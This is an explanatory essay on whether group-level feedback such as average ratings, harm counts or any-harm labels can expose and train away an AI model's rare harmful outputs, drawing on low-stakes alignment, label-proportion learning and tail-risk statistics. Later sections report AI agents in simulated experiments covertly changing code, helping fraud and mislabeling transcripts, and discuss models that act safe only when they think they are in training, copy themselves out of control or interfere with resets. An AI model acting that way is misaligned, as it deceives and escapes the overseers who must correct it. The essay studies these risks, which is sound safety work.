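# Can group-level feedback catch rare harmful outputs from a model that is usually good?

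## Group-level feedback and rare harmful outputs

Group-level feedback is a score or label for a set of an AI model's outputs that doesn't identify which output earned it. Much of what developers know about their models comes from such feedback, such as an average user rating, a count of bad answers in a sample, or a single pass or fail for a task with many steps. This feedback is easy to collect, and sometimes it is the only kind available. It becomes a problem when the failures that matter are rare, because a model can do well on almost every output and still do serious harm with a few.

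Take an assistant that produces a harmful output once in 10,000 times, and suppose its developer gets feedback on groups of 100 outputs. About 99 groups in 100 are then clean. Roughly 1 in 100 contains a harmful output, and only about 1 in 20,000 contains two or more. Can feedback on the groups lead the developer to the harmful outputs and help to get rid of them? (The assistant is hypothetical, and the arithmetic about it is illustration, not a published result.)

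The harm rate in the example is realistic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, from one week of December 2025, for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe potential for each kind of distortion appeared in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. The most common kind, in which the assistant might for instance confirm a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. They estimate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. These conversations had the potential for harm, but the study did not confirm that harm occurred.

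### Three kinds of group feedback

Suppose someone scores each of the assistant's outputs from 0 to 10. Ordinary outputs average 8, and a harmful one gets 0. The developer sees one of three summaries of each group of outputs, not the individual scores. A group average is the mean score. A group count, or label proportion, is the number or fraction of harmful outputs. An any-harm label records whether the group contains at least one harmful output.

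| Feedback | Clean group | Group with one harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| Group average | 8.00 | 7.92 |
| Group count | 0 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Any-harm label | no | yes |

Let y be 1 for a harmful output and 0 for any other. The group count is the sum of the y values over the k outputs in the group, and the any-harm label is their maximum. The group average is a poor signal of harm mainly because each score also reflects helpfulness, tone, length and whatever else affects the score. If single scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 of them varies by about 0.1 through chance alone, so about one clean group in five would show a drop of 0.08 or more, to 7.92 or lower. The group count has no such noise if the counting is accurate. The any-harm label is coarser, since it is "yes" whether the group holds one harmful output or thirty, but this hardly matters at a harm rate of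 1 in 10,000 because groups rarely contain more than one.

### Graders, rewards and training

A grader is whatever assigns the score, whether a person, another AI model or a piece of code. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, describes the trade-offs among them. Code is fast and cheap but tends to reject good answers that don't match an expected pattern. Model graders can score open-ended answers, but their scores vary from run to run and developers have to check them against human judgment. Human experts set the standard but are slow and expensive. Even a low error rate matters when harms are rare. A grader that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless outputs would raise about 1,000 false alarms over a million of the example assistant's outputs, which contain only 100 real harms.

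In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward the actions that brought more reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, but after many rounds of trial and error it learns to heat the room when it is cold. The thermostat gets a reward at every step. An aggregate reward is one number for a whole sequence of steps or set of outputs, so the training algorithm has to divide the credit among them.

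Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through the release of ChatGPT, has three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. People then compare pairs of responses, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a given response. Finally, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model toward higher scores. As Lambert explains, the score usually covers the complete response rather than each word. So even a method that collects feedback one response at a time uses group-level feedback, where the group is the words in a response.

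### Where coarse feedback comes from

Group-level feedback is used partly because reviewing outputs individually is slow and expensive. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) point out in *Clio* that users send millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read, and that some of the content would distress reviewers. Even for a single response, one overall verdict is quicker and cheaper to collect than a mark for every sentence. Makhija, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) note in *FRACTAL* that feedback on language models has traditionally been given for whole responses. AI graders make review cheaper. Clio, Anthropic's system for summarizing how people use its models, processed 100,000 conversations for about $49.

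The second obstacle, privacy, remains even when machines do the reading. Clio clusters conversations by topic and shows analysts summaries of the clusters, not the conversations themselves. It discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations; *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives a minimum of 50 chats as an example. This protects individuals, but it can also remove the cases a safety team would want to see. A hundred harmful conversations in a million, scattered over many topics, might never form a cluster large enough to be kept.

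The standard example of privacy-driven aggregation comes from online advertising. Someone clicks an ad on a news site and later buys something on the advertiser's site. Linking the two events means tracking that person across the web, which several browsers now restrict. As Applebaum, Dick and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions*, the news site has a list of clicks and the number of purchases that followed, but can't match them up. It still needs a prediction for each click, because those predictions feed the automated auctions for ad space. In October 2025, Google announced that it would retire its own ad reporting system and work on a shared web standard instead (Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*). In the September 2026 draft of that standard, W3C's *Attribution Level 1* (2026), browsers produce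 encrypted reports, and a separate service adds them up, mixes in random noise and returns only totals.

The field of learning from label proportions studies how to judge single items from such totals. Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions*, date its early work to the mid-2000s and connect its recent revival with privacy in online business. The learner sees every item in full but lacks the individual labels, like a developer who has all of a model's outputs on file and a count of the bad ones. An analyst using Clio has less to work with because they cannot open the conversations. Pooled labels also arise outside advertising, as in the aggregated election data that Wager, Blocker and Cardin (2015) used in *Weakly supervised clustering*.

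Any-harm labels have an older literature, multiple-instance learning, which began in drug research. A molecule can take many shapes, and an experiment can show that the molecule has an effect without showing which shape produced it. Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez turned this into a learning problem in 1997. Early algorithms searched each group for the responsible item, according to the short history in *A Vector Symbolic Approach to Multiple Instance Learning* (2025), and looser assumptions came in as the method spread to images and text. Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016), in *Multiple Instance Learning*, a survey of the field, call the positive items in a group its witnesses. The witness rate is their share of a positive group, and for the example assistant it is almost always 1%. (Both fields say "bag" where this text says "group".)

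Most of these researchers were studying clicks, molecules and medical scans rather than AI alignment, so each theorem needs a separate argument about whether it carries over to a language model's rare harmful outputs. Makhija and colleagues do apply these methods to language models, but for quality rather than safety. They treat a response as a group of sentences. They use learning from label proportions when the response's score is the average of its sentences' scores, and multiple-instance learning when the best or worst sentence determines the score.

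Rewards that arrive only at the end of a task are another large source of coarse feedback. A model may take dozens of steps to solve a mathematics problem and receive a single reward based on its final answer. Checking that answer is cheap, but *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes correctness labels for each step as "prohibitively expensive" to collect from people.

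In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to two random sets of users and compares the averages, such as the share of thumbs-up ratings. Anthropic lists A/B tests among the signals it uses to improve its coding agent, and OpenAI used them in 2025 to judge an update to its GPT-4o model. The group is everyone who received a given version, which may be millions of people.

### Steps, responses and users

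The group can be the steps of one response, a batch of responses, or the conversations of a whole population. The same formulas apply at each level, but the items in a group relate to each other differently, so a result for one level may not hold at another.

Steps in a chain of reasoning depend on each other. After one false step, the later ones inherit the error, so it no longer makes sense to judge each step alone. Jia and colleagues therefore label the response up to a given step, so that every step from the first error onward counts as wrong. One early mistake can then make most steps in a group count as wrong, whereas in a batch of 100 responses with one harmful output, the other 99 are still harmless.

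Responses to different users come closer to independent draws, which the arithmetic for the example assistant assumes, but independence depends on how the batch is formed. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those on software development. A batch of 100 conversations would contain about eight such cases on average if all were about relationships and lifestyle, but fewer than one if all were about software development. A harm rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the inputs it covers.

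Grouping at the level of users can reveal harm that no single output contains. Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, coordinated misuse that was not visible in individual conversations. The one-in-10,000 assistant is the opposite case, because all of the harm is contained in single outputs.

### Measuring, finding and training away

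A developer worried about rare harm has to measure the harm rate, find the harmful outputs, and train the model to stop producing them. Feedback can work well for one of these tasks and be nearly useless for another, but people often don't distinguish between them when they discuss whether feedback is "good enough".

Counting the harmful outputs in each group measures the overall harm rate as accurately as labeling every output. A million outputs make 10,000 groups, the counts add up to about 100, and dividing by a million gives the rate. Labels that record only whether a group contains any harmful output do almost as well, since about 100 groups would be labeled "yes" and few of those would contain a second harmful output. Average scores are inadequate even for measuring the rate. The harmful outputs lower the overall mean from 8 to 7.9992, which is less than the chance variation of about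 0.001 in a mean of a million scores, so a developer with only averages could not tell this assistant from a harmless one.

Finding the individual harmful outputs is harder. If the feedback gives the number of harmful outputs in each group, or just whether there are any, the developer can read only the hundred or so flagged groups. That means reading 10,000 outputs instead of a million, but still about 100 for each harmful one. Checking low-scoring groups would work much worse, because about 2,100 clean groups would score 7.92 or below, along with about 50 that contain harm.

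The developer could also train a classifier on the group labels and use it to identify the harmful outputs. Carbonneau and colleagues warn that a classifier's accuracy on groups is a poor guide to its accuracy on individual items. If a group contains a harmful output and the classifier flags a harmless one instead, it still labels the group correctly. If it wrongly flags 1% of the outputs in every clean group, it is right about 99% of those outputs but wrong about every one of those groups. A developer who needs to find the harmful outputs themselves therefore has to test the classifier on individual outputs.

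Sometimes people only want to measure a problem. Sharma and colleagues used Clio to obtain rates and descriptions of typical patterns, and they read users' conversations only with permission. This was enough to establish how common the problem is, but it didn't give anyone a list of harmful conversations to review.

Training a failure away requires more than knowing that it occurs in 1 in 10,000 outputs, because the rate does not identify what to change. If the algorithm penalizes all 100 outputs in a group equally for one bad group result, it penalizes 99 good outputs along with the bad one, and the difference between them can emerge only over many groups (the theorems on group counts cover how many). However, training does not always need someone to find the fault first. RLHF improves responses word by word although nobody scores the words, because features that recur in well-liked responses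 are rewarded over many examples. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs provides far fewer examples to learn from.

There are broadly three views on whether group-level feedback can catch rare harmful outputs. The first is that averages suffice as long as no small number of outputs can do serious or irreversible damage. The second is that averages hide the tail, the model's rare worst outputs, which is where the danger lies. The third is that group-level feedback works if the grader checks whether a group contains any harm at all. These views differ on whether a model's individual faults can be learned from group counts, whether one reward for a whole episode can expose one bad step, how rare a failure can be before sampling misses it, and what happens when users reward the harmful output.

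## The case that average performance is enough when single outputs carry little harm

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out the best-developed argument for relying on averages. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of the decisions an AI system makes. In that case, only the system's average behavior matters, over a period much longer than its developer needs to collect new data and retrain it. An assistant that drafts product descriptions probably fits this definition, but a system that could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people does not, because retraining would come too late.

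A model trained on one set of inputs may behave badly in unforeseen ways when users bring it different ones. The argument is that developers don't have to foresee these failures in a low-stakes setting, because they can keep training the model on the decisions that actually come up, including the ones it gets wrong. When the inputs change, performance drops for a while and then recovers, and the mistakes made in the meantime do little harm in total because no single decision matters much. For the same reason, developers can aim for good average performance and don't need special methods to find the worst case.

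The developer still needs a reward that scores outputs correctly, since retraining only corrects what the reward marks as wrong. Christiano wanted to isolate this problem. Daniel Ziegler, interviewed in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), says that one half of alignment is the difficulty people have in judging whether an AI system's action was good, and the other half is avoiding catastrophes. Low-stakes alignment covers only the first half. Christiano offered it as a subproblem to solve first, and endorsed a summary of the post that said the low-stakes assumption was not expected to hold in practice.

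### The formal version

Suppose the system receives inputs x[1] to x[T] and gives outputs y[1] to y[T]. Let U[t](y) be the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and then behaves as an aligned system would at every later step. Let ρ be the most that U[t] can differ between two possible outputs, which caps the damage any one decision can do. Let d be the delay, in decisions, before the developer can train on a given decision. (Christiano writes k for the delay, but here k is the group size.) The low-stakes goal is to come within O(ρd√T) of an aligned system's total utility, where O means "up to a constant factor".

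The product ρd is roughly the damage the system can do before retraining catches up, and the bound is useful only if that damage is small compared with everything at stake. As decisions accumulate, the average loss the bound allows shrinks toward zero, but the total keeps growing. With the constant set to 1 and a delay of 100 decisions, the bound allows a total loss of 100,000ρ after a million decisions, or 0.1ρ per decision. After 100 million decisions, it allows 1,000,000ρ in total but only 0.01ρ per decision.

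Why should training on single decisions achieve this? Write y\*[t] for what the aligned system would output at step t. Outputting y[t] and behaving well ever after has the same value as arriving at step t+1 in the resulting world and behaving well from there:

U[t+1](y\*[t+1]) = U[t](y[t])

The total shortfall is therefore the sum of the shortfalls for each decision, U[t](y\*[t]) − U[t](y[t]). Reinforcement learning on individual decisions reduces these terms. Known theorems give the √T bound for stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, if the loss function is convex and so has no false minimum to get stuck in.

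Neural networks don't meet that condition, so Christiano has a heuristic argument for them but no proof. If gradient descent fails to find the best model, it should hold back aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. One commenter doubted this step because, if people would otherwise do the work and do it better than any model the developer could train, matching the best trainable model isn't enough. The true utilities are also unavailable, because some consequences take years to show. Christiano therefore accepts the weaker goal of doing as well as the aligned system by our best current estimate.

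### Training on the average of a group

Christiano's argument concerns average performance, not group labels, and its formal version scores each decision separately. Whether the argument still holds when the developer sees only each group's average score is a separate question. This section answers it with an illustrative calculation that does not come from Christiano's post.

Let s_i be the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make output i more likely (formally, the gradient of the log-probability of that output given its input). Let r_i be the output's reward minus the overall mean reward. An ordinary policy-gradient method moves the parameters along r_i s_i, averaged over many outputs. Now give every output in a group of k the group's average reward instead. The expected update from output i becomes

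E[(1/k) Σ_j r_j s_i] = (1/k) E[r_i s_i] + (1/k) Σ_{j≠i} E[r_j] E[s_i] = (1/k) E[r_i s_i]

The middle terms vanish because s_i averages to zero. It does so because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, so making some likelier makes others less likely. The expected update keeps its direction and only shrinks by a factor of k, which the developer can undo by multiplying by k.

Group-level feedback makes the update noisier. After the rescaling, output i contributes r_i s_i, as before, plus the other k − 1 rewards multiplied by s_i. Those extra terms cancel out over many groups, but each adds about as much variance as the output's own reward, so the total variance is about k times larger. The developer has to average over about k times as many outputs to get an equally precise update.

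In the running example, with groups of 100, a harmful output scores 8 points below the mean, but the total of the other 99 scores varies randomly by about 10 points. In roughly one case in five, the other scores more than offset the harmful output's low score, and the update makes that output *more* likely.

Over many cases, group-level feedback does make harmful outputs less likely. This happens faster than the factor of 100 suggests if the harmful outputs share a feature the model can learn to avoid, so that their updates all push the same way. In that direction, feedback on groups of k outputs needs about 1 + (k − 1)σ²/δ² times as much data as individual rewards, where σ is the spread of ordinary scores and δ is how far a harmful output falls below them. With σ = 1 and δ = 8, that is about 2.5 times as much for groups of 100 and about 160 times for groups of 10,000. The factor is small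 for groups of 100 because harmful outputs are so rare that even individual rewards give a noisy estimate. It rises to about 26 if a harmful output scores 6 instead of 0. But noise in every other direction still grows a hundredfold, and without more data or smaller steps it could damage the rest of what the model has learned.

The training algorithm has access to the outputs themselves as well as the mean score, so it can in effect compare groups that contain a certain kind of output with groups that don't. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the mean of a million scores doesn't distinguish the assistant from a harmless one.

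The calculation assumes that each output is drawn independently once its input is fixed. Groups of similar inputs satisfy this, but their scores tend to rise and fall together, and then the noise grows faster than k. The steps of a single task don't satisfy it, because early steps change later ones, so one reward for many steps needs separate analysis. Errors in the individual scores also carry over into the average, so if graders score harm as good, training on averages will teach the model to do harm. The mean weights a rare harm only by its frequency, while some other objectives put extra weight on the worst outputs.

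### What a week's delay costs

Group averages thus slow correction but don't misdirect it. How much the delay matters depends on the harm done in the meantime. Suppose the example assistant produces 10 million outputs a day, and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. It would then produce 1,000 harmful outputs a day, or 7,000 in the week before the developer retrains it. If each costs $5 in refunds and apologies, the week costs $35,000, spread over 70 million outputs.

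Suppose that one in every 10,000 harmful outputs does irreversible damage. The expected number of such outputs in a week is 0.7, so the chance of at least one is about even. The figures below are illustrative and assume that retraining removes the fault completely.

| Delay before retraining | Harmful outputs | Cost at $5 each | Chance of irreversible damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 7,000 | $35,000 | 50% |
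| One day | 1,000 | $5,000 | 10% |
| One hour | 42 | $210 | 0.4% |

Faster correction helps in both cases, but in the first the developer can decide that $35,000 is acceptable. In the second, reducing the chance of disaster to one in a million would require correcting the model after less than a second of traffic. No retraining process is that fast, so some other safeguard has to stop the output before it takes effect.

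Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the usual guarantees for learning from experience allow arbitrarily many mistakes, of arbitrary severity, as long as the average loss goes to zero. If a system makes a million decisions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, its average loss looks tiny, but at least one catastrophe is almost certain. They therefore ask for a much stronger guarantee, that the *total* extra chance of catastrophe, compared with a human or other mentor, go to zero as the number of decisions grows.

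A system can't learn to avoid catastrophe by trial and error, since any untried action might be the fatal one. Letting it ask a mentor what to do is provably not enough on its own. In the worst case, a system that asks only rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor could certainly avoid one. But if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn, and an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones, both the extra risk and the rate of asking go to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on this result with an agent that follows its usual algorithm in familiar states and asks for help in unfamiliar ones.

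This feedback is quite unlike a group average. The mentor steps in before the action, and on one particular decision.

### Making a setting low-stakes

How much harm a single output can do depends partly on how a developer deploys the system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a deployment where that harm might be small. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. The paper's hypothetical case covers an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre. Throughout, AI systems debate whether the agent's actions are correct, a judge modelled on human judgment decides, and the developers keep retraining the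 agent on the results.

They also add a term to Christiano's bound to allow for an imperfect reward, making it O(ρd√T + ρε′T), where ε′ is the fraction of cases the system still gets wrong after successful training. The new term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, T, so the bound on average loss never falls below about ρε′. If ε′ were 1 in 10,000, the example assistant would still produce 1,000 harmful outputs a day however often its developer retrained it.

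Buhl and colleagues can't say which errors will remain, so they assume the worst about each one and base their argument on how many bad actions it would take to do serious damage. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and errs once in 10,000 on average, and that its errors are independent. If a single bad action is enough to sabotage the research, about 63% of runs are exposed. If sabotage takes ten, the chance falls to about 1 in 9 million.

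Independence is a strong assumption for a system that might be working against its developers. An average error rate over 1,000 such runs leaves room for 1,000 bad actions, which could all fall in the same run. Buhl and colleagues do worry about the reverse case, in which a plan builds up over many runs. The resets are meant to prevent this, but the agent might interfere with them, or its copies might coordinate without communicating because they are the same underlying system. They also see a risk that misleading but not false statements could slowly distort research without the debates catching them.

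They say the argument "is not strong with current techniques" and the low-stakes claim "probably will not hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems". They still think it could cover some important uses, such as having early, carefully contained systems do alignment research. One of their ideas for going further is to judge candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out. They also hope that human judges make fewer mistakes on severe errors than on trivial ones. If so, the remaining errors would mostly be harmless and the average would be a better guide than it looks, but this conjecture would need testing.

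### Objections to the assumption

Commenters on Christiano's post asked how much the argument depended on the low-stakes assumption. One wondered whether treating low stakes as fixed might favor training methods that raise the stakes in the real world. For instance, a system that learns continuously from live data gives attackers more chances to corrupt it. Christiano held that the assumption describes the problem and not the method, so any high stakes a method creates count against it, but conceded that this distinction isn't strict because the utilities in the formal definition depend partly on the training procedure.

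The commenter who worried about raising the stakes also thought the argument solves less of the hard problem than it seems to. The model never has to handle a new situation without help, because it will soon be trained on it. But somebody has to score its behavior, so the reward now has to be right about every new case, just as the model would have had to be. I find this the most telling comment for anyone who relies on group feedback, since an average rating is no better than the raters' understanding of what they are rating.

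Harms can also build up unseen. Christiano himself raises the possibility that, even in a world full of safeguards that make any big change slow, a situation could "deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand. Every decision in that world is low-stakes and retraining is quick enough, but retraining doesn't stop the decline because nobody marks the pieces as bad.

Harm can also build up in a way that falls outside the low-stakes setting. A disaster might have 100 preconditions, each harmless by itself. Under the formal definition, the first 99 cause no loss, because U is calculated as if the system behaves well from then on and so never completes the set. The hundredth accounts for the entire loss, which makes ρ enormous even though that step may look as harmless as the others. A developer therefore can't establish that stakes are low by looking at outputs one at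 a time.

In a later exchange, Christiano argued that good oversight probably does produce good average behavior, though he called this an empirical claim about how training works. A critic replied that developers have no way to shape a model's real goal, and that a model with the wrong goal would have it on every prompt, so good average behavior is little evidence of alignment. The two positions differ mainly where stakes are high. A model that behaves well only until it gets a chance to do something irreversible could have an excellent average, but the low-stakes assumption rules out that chance by definition.

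### Are current agents still low-stakes?

A chatbot usually depends on a person to act on its output, while an agent can send an email or change a database itself. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that agents take through its public API. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard.

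These numbers suggest that most agent actions were low-stakes in early 2026. They may even overstate the risk, because "irreversible" covers actions as minor as emailing a customer, and some of the riskiest-looking actions were probably tests. But Anthropic looked at each call in isolation, which would miss harm that builds up over a sequence. Humans were also involved in fewer calls on more complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%). Anthropic cautions that the averages can hide the riskiest deployments, which it expects to become more common.

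If the example assistant's 10 million daily outputs were tool calls like these, 0.8% of them, or 80,000 a day, would be irreversible. About 8 of those would be harmful if harm were equally common among reversible and irreversible actions.

The condition that single outputs carry little harm may not hold. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), about its model Claude Mythos Preview, discusses misbehavior that training has failed to remove and that appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic sees the main risk in rare actions that a model might take reliably in contexts that also happen to offer a chance of large impact. It expects such coincidences to be "rare, but possible". Misbehavior in those contexts would barely change an average over all contexts.

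The same update says that Anthropic uses Mythos Preview extensively as an autonomous agent inside the company, and that the model's limited access is no longer enough by itself to rule out any of the routes to serious harm that Anthropic considers. The update still puts the overall risk at "very low".

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulated experiments in which frontier models, acting as agents, covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened next. Such case studies show that the behavior is possible, but they don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use.

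In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In that assessment, the company's reasoning about reversible threats is close to Christiano's. It argues that a misbehaving model would probably try more than once, some attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, and staff would notice at least one and fix the problem. Anthropic argues separately about irreversible threats, such as a model copying itself out of the company's control. For these, it has to show that it would stop the model before the harm occurs, because a correction after the first success may come too late.

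## The case that averages hide rare failures

Christiano's argument leaves out settings where a single output could be a disaster. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, examines those settings in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. The paper starts from the fact that developers typically train models to do well on average. A model that is almost always safe scores nearly as well on average as one that is always safe, so this kind of training can leave rare but very harmful behavior largely uncontrolled.

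The center's example is an AI engineering assistant that reads a project description and suggests what to do. It should help with many kinds of projects but never suggest anything that would cause large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. The developer has a "catastrophe detector" that checks whether a suggestion would lead to such harm. They can use it in training, but running it on every suggestion afterward isn't practical, so they need to know how likely the finished assistant is to set it off.

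Suppose the assistant fails on 1 project in 100 million, and the developer trains it on a million projects. There is a 99% chance that none of the million triggers the failure. In that case, the training algorithm has nothing to correct, however heavy the penalty for a catastrophe. After deployment, an assistant handling 10 million projects a day would fail about once every ten days.

Developers can also use adversarial training, in which a red team searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and the developer trains the model until it no longer misbehaves on them. The Alignment Research Center gives several reasons why this may not be enough. Users will try things the red team didn't think of, and some may have more resources than the red team had to search for harmful inputs. A capable model might behave well whenever its input suggests that it is being trained. And if bad inputs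 are rare enough, no practical search will find any.

A model that only pretends to be safe would sometimes misjudge whether it was in training. The center argues that catastrophic actions are too complex to happen by accident, so even very rare misjudgments would make such a model far more likely to cause a catastrophe than a safe one. Both models' chances of causing one could still be too small for a red team to notice. The center therefore wants to estimate these probabilities from the network's inner workings, without finding a bad input. Its methods had not yet produced better estimates than sampling.

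This argument shows that good average performance can't rule out a catastrophe, but not that any particular model is dangerous. It also relies on a detector that the center admits it doesn't know how to build. The evidence is better for a milder claim, that current models have rare bad behaviors that average-case tests miss. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), researchers got ten open-weight and two frontier models to consume resources excessively, which the models rarely do under ordinary prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that an innocuous rephrasing of a query can change the probability of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude, so an average over many phrasings is a poor guide to the worst one.

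### How much an average dilutes a failure

Let s be the standard deviation of ordinary scores and D the number of points a harmful output loses. In a group of k outputs, one harmful output lowers the average by D/k, while chance alone moves it by about s/√k. If D is 10s and the group has 100 outputs, the drop equals one standard deviation of the group average, slightly more than the example assistant's 0.8.

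Collecting more groups helps, but slowly. Over n outputs, a harm rate of p lowers the overall mean by pD, and chance moves the mean by about s/√n. For the drop to be three times the chance variation, the developer needs

n = 9s²/(p²D²)

With D = 10s and a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, detecting the harm from an average takes 9 million outputs. Someone who reads outputs one at a time and recognizes harm when they see it needs to read only about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding a harmful one.

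| Harm rate | Outputs needed to see it in the overall average | Outputs to read for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 million | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 90 billion | 3 million |

When a failure becomes 100 times rarer, someone who reads each output needs 100 times as many outputs to detect it, but a developer who sees only the average needs 10,000 times as many.

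Even these figures understate how much data is needed, because they assume the developer knows exactly what a harmless version of the model would score. In an A/B test, the developer has to estimate both means, which raises the requirement from 9 million outputs to 18 million for each version. The drop is also only a thousandth of a standard deviation. A slight change in who uses the assistant or what they ask about could shift the mean by as much, and more data wouldn't remove that error.

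The rating scale also limits D. On a scale from 0 to 10, an output that ruins someone's life can't score lower than one that is merely useless. Detecting a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 from a million scores would require each harmful output to score 30 standard deviations below normal, but the example assistant's scale allows a drop of only 8. The average score is therefore different from the average harm, the quantity the low-stakes argument is about.

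### Finding a few bad scores among many

Statisticians worked on this problem long before it was applied to language models. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, considered cases such as the early stages of a bioweapon attack, when a few places in a region report slightly more symptoms than usual and nobody knows which places to watch. They assume n independent scores, rescaled so that ordinary ones have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Either all the scores are ordinary, or a small fraction ε come from a distribution whose mean is higher by μ. The task is to tell which is true. For harmful outputs, each score would be the number of points lost, so a higher score is worse.

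If harmful outputs make up a fraction ε of n outputs and raise their scores by about μ each, they raise the total by about nεμ, while chance moves the total by about √n. The ratio of the first to the second is εμ√n. If ε shrinks faster than 1/√n as n grows, and μ grows only slowly, this ratio goes to zero and the mean becomes useless for detecting the harm. For a million outputs, 1/√n is 1 in 1,000, so a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 is well below it.

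Tests that look at individual extreme scores can still succeed. Write ε = n^(−β), with β between 1/2 and 1, and μ = √(2r ln n). A higher β makes the affected scores rarer, and a higher r makes them more extreme. The statistician Yuri Ingster had worked out how large r has to be:

r > β − 1/2, if 1/2 < β ≤ 3/4

r > (1 − √(1 − β))², if 3/4 < β < 1

Above this detection boundary, the best test makes almost no errors once n is large enough, while every test fails below it. When β is at least 3/4, checking only the most extreme score is enough. When β is smaller, meaning the affected scores are less rare, checking only that score can miss failures that a better test would catch.

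Donoho and Jin showed that a method called higher criticism works everywhere above the boundary, even if the user doesn't know ε or μ. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey's story about a young researcher who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Higher criticism compares the observed and expected counts at many thresholds and takes the largest excess, measured in standard deviations. When the affected scores are only slightly unusual, the best threshold is around 2μ, twice their average. Few scores of either kind are that high, but ordinary scores become rare faster than affected ones as the threshold rises.

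For a million outputs and a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, β is 2/3 and the detection boundary is at r = 1/6, or about 2.1 standard deviations. The example assistant's harmful outputs are 8 standard deviations below normal, so a developer with individual scores needs no special test to find them. The hundred harmful outputs all score 0, while the lowest ordinary score in a million would be around 3, but averaging the scores hides this difference.

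The boundary describes what happens as n grows without limit, and it is too optimistic at realistic sizes. Suppose harmful outputs scored 2.2 standard deviations below normal on average, just past the boundary. Among a million outputs, one or two harmful ones and about five ordinary ones would then score more than 4.4 standard deviations below normal, so nobody could be confident that anything was wrong. If harmful outputs averaged 4 standard deviations below normal, about 31 of them would score more than 4.5 below, along with three or four ordinary ones, and the excess would be obvious.

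The same theory can show whether a developer who has only group averages could do better by studying all of them instead of the overall mean. Each group average is now treated as a single score. The table applies this to a million of the example assistant's outputs, assuming that ordinary scores are normally distributed.

| Outputs per group | Number of groups | Share containing harm | Drop from one harmful output, in standard deviations of the group average | Can the developer tell that something is wrong? |
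|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 8 | At a glance |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 2.5 | Usually, from the lowest averages |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.8 | Not reliably |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 0.25 | No |

The asymptotic result can be misleading for groups of 100. Here β is 1/2, where the boundary falls to zero, so in theory any drop is detectable with enough data. But Donoho and Jin calculated the expected signal for a slightly easier case, with r = 0.05. With a million observations, it was about 1.6, while the highest value that chance alone tends to produce was about 2.3. Even with ten billion observations, the signal was still below the highest value expected from chance. The example developer has 10,000 groups. A direct calculation shows that for any test of those averages, even one designed knowing the harm rate and the size of the drop, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate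 add up to at least about 40%.

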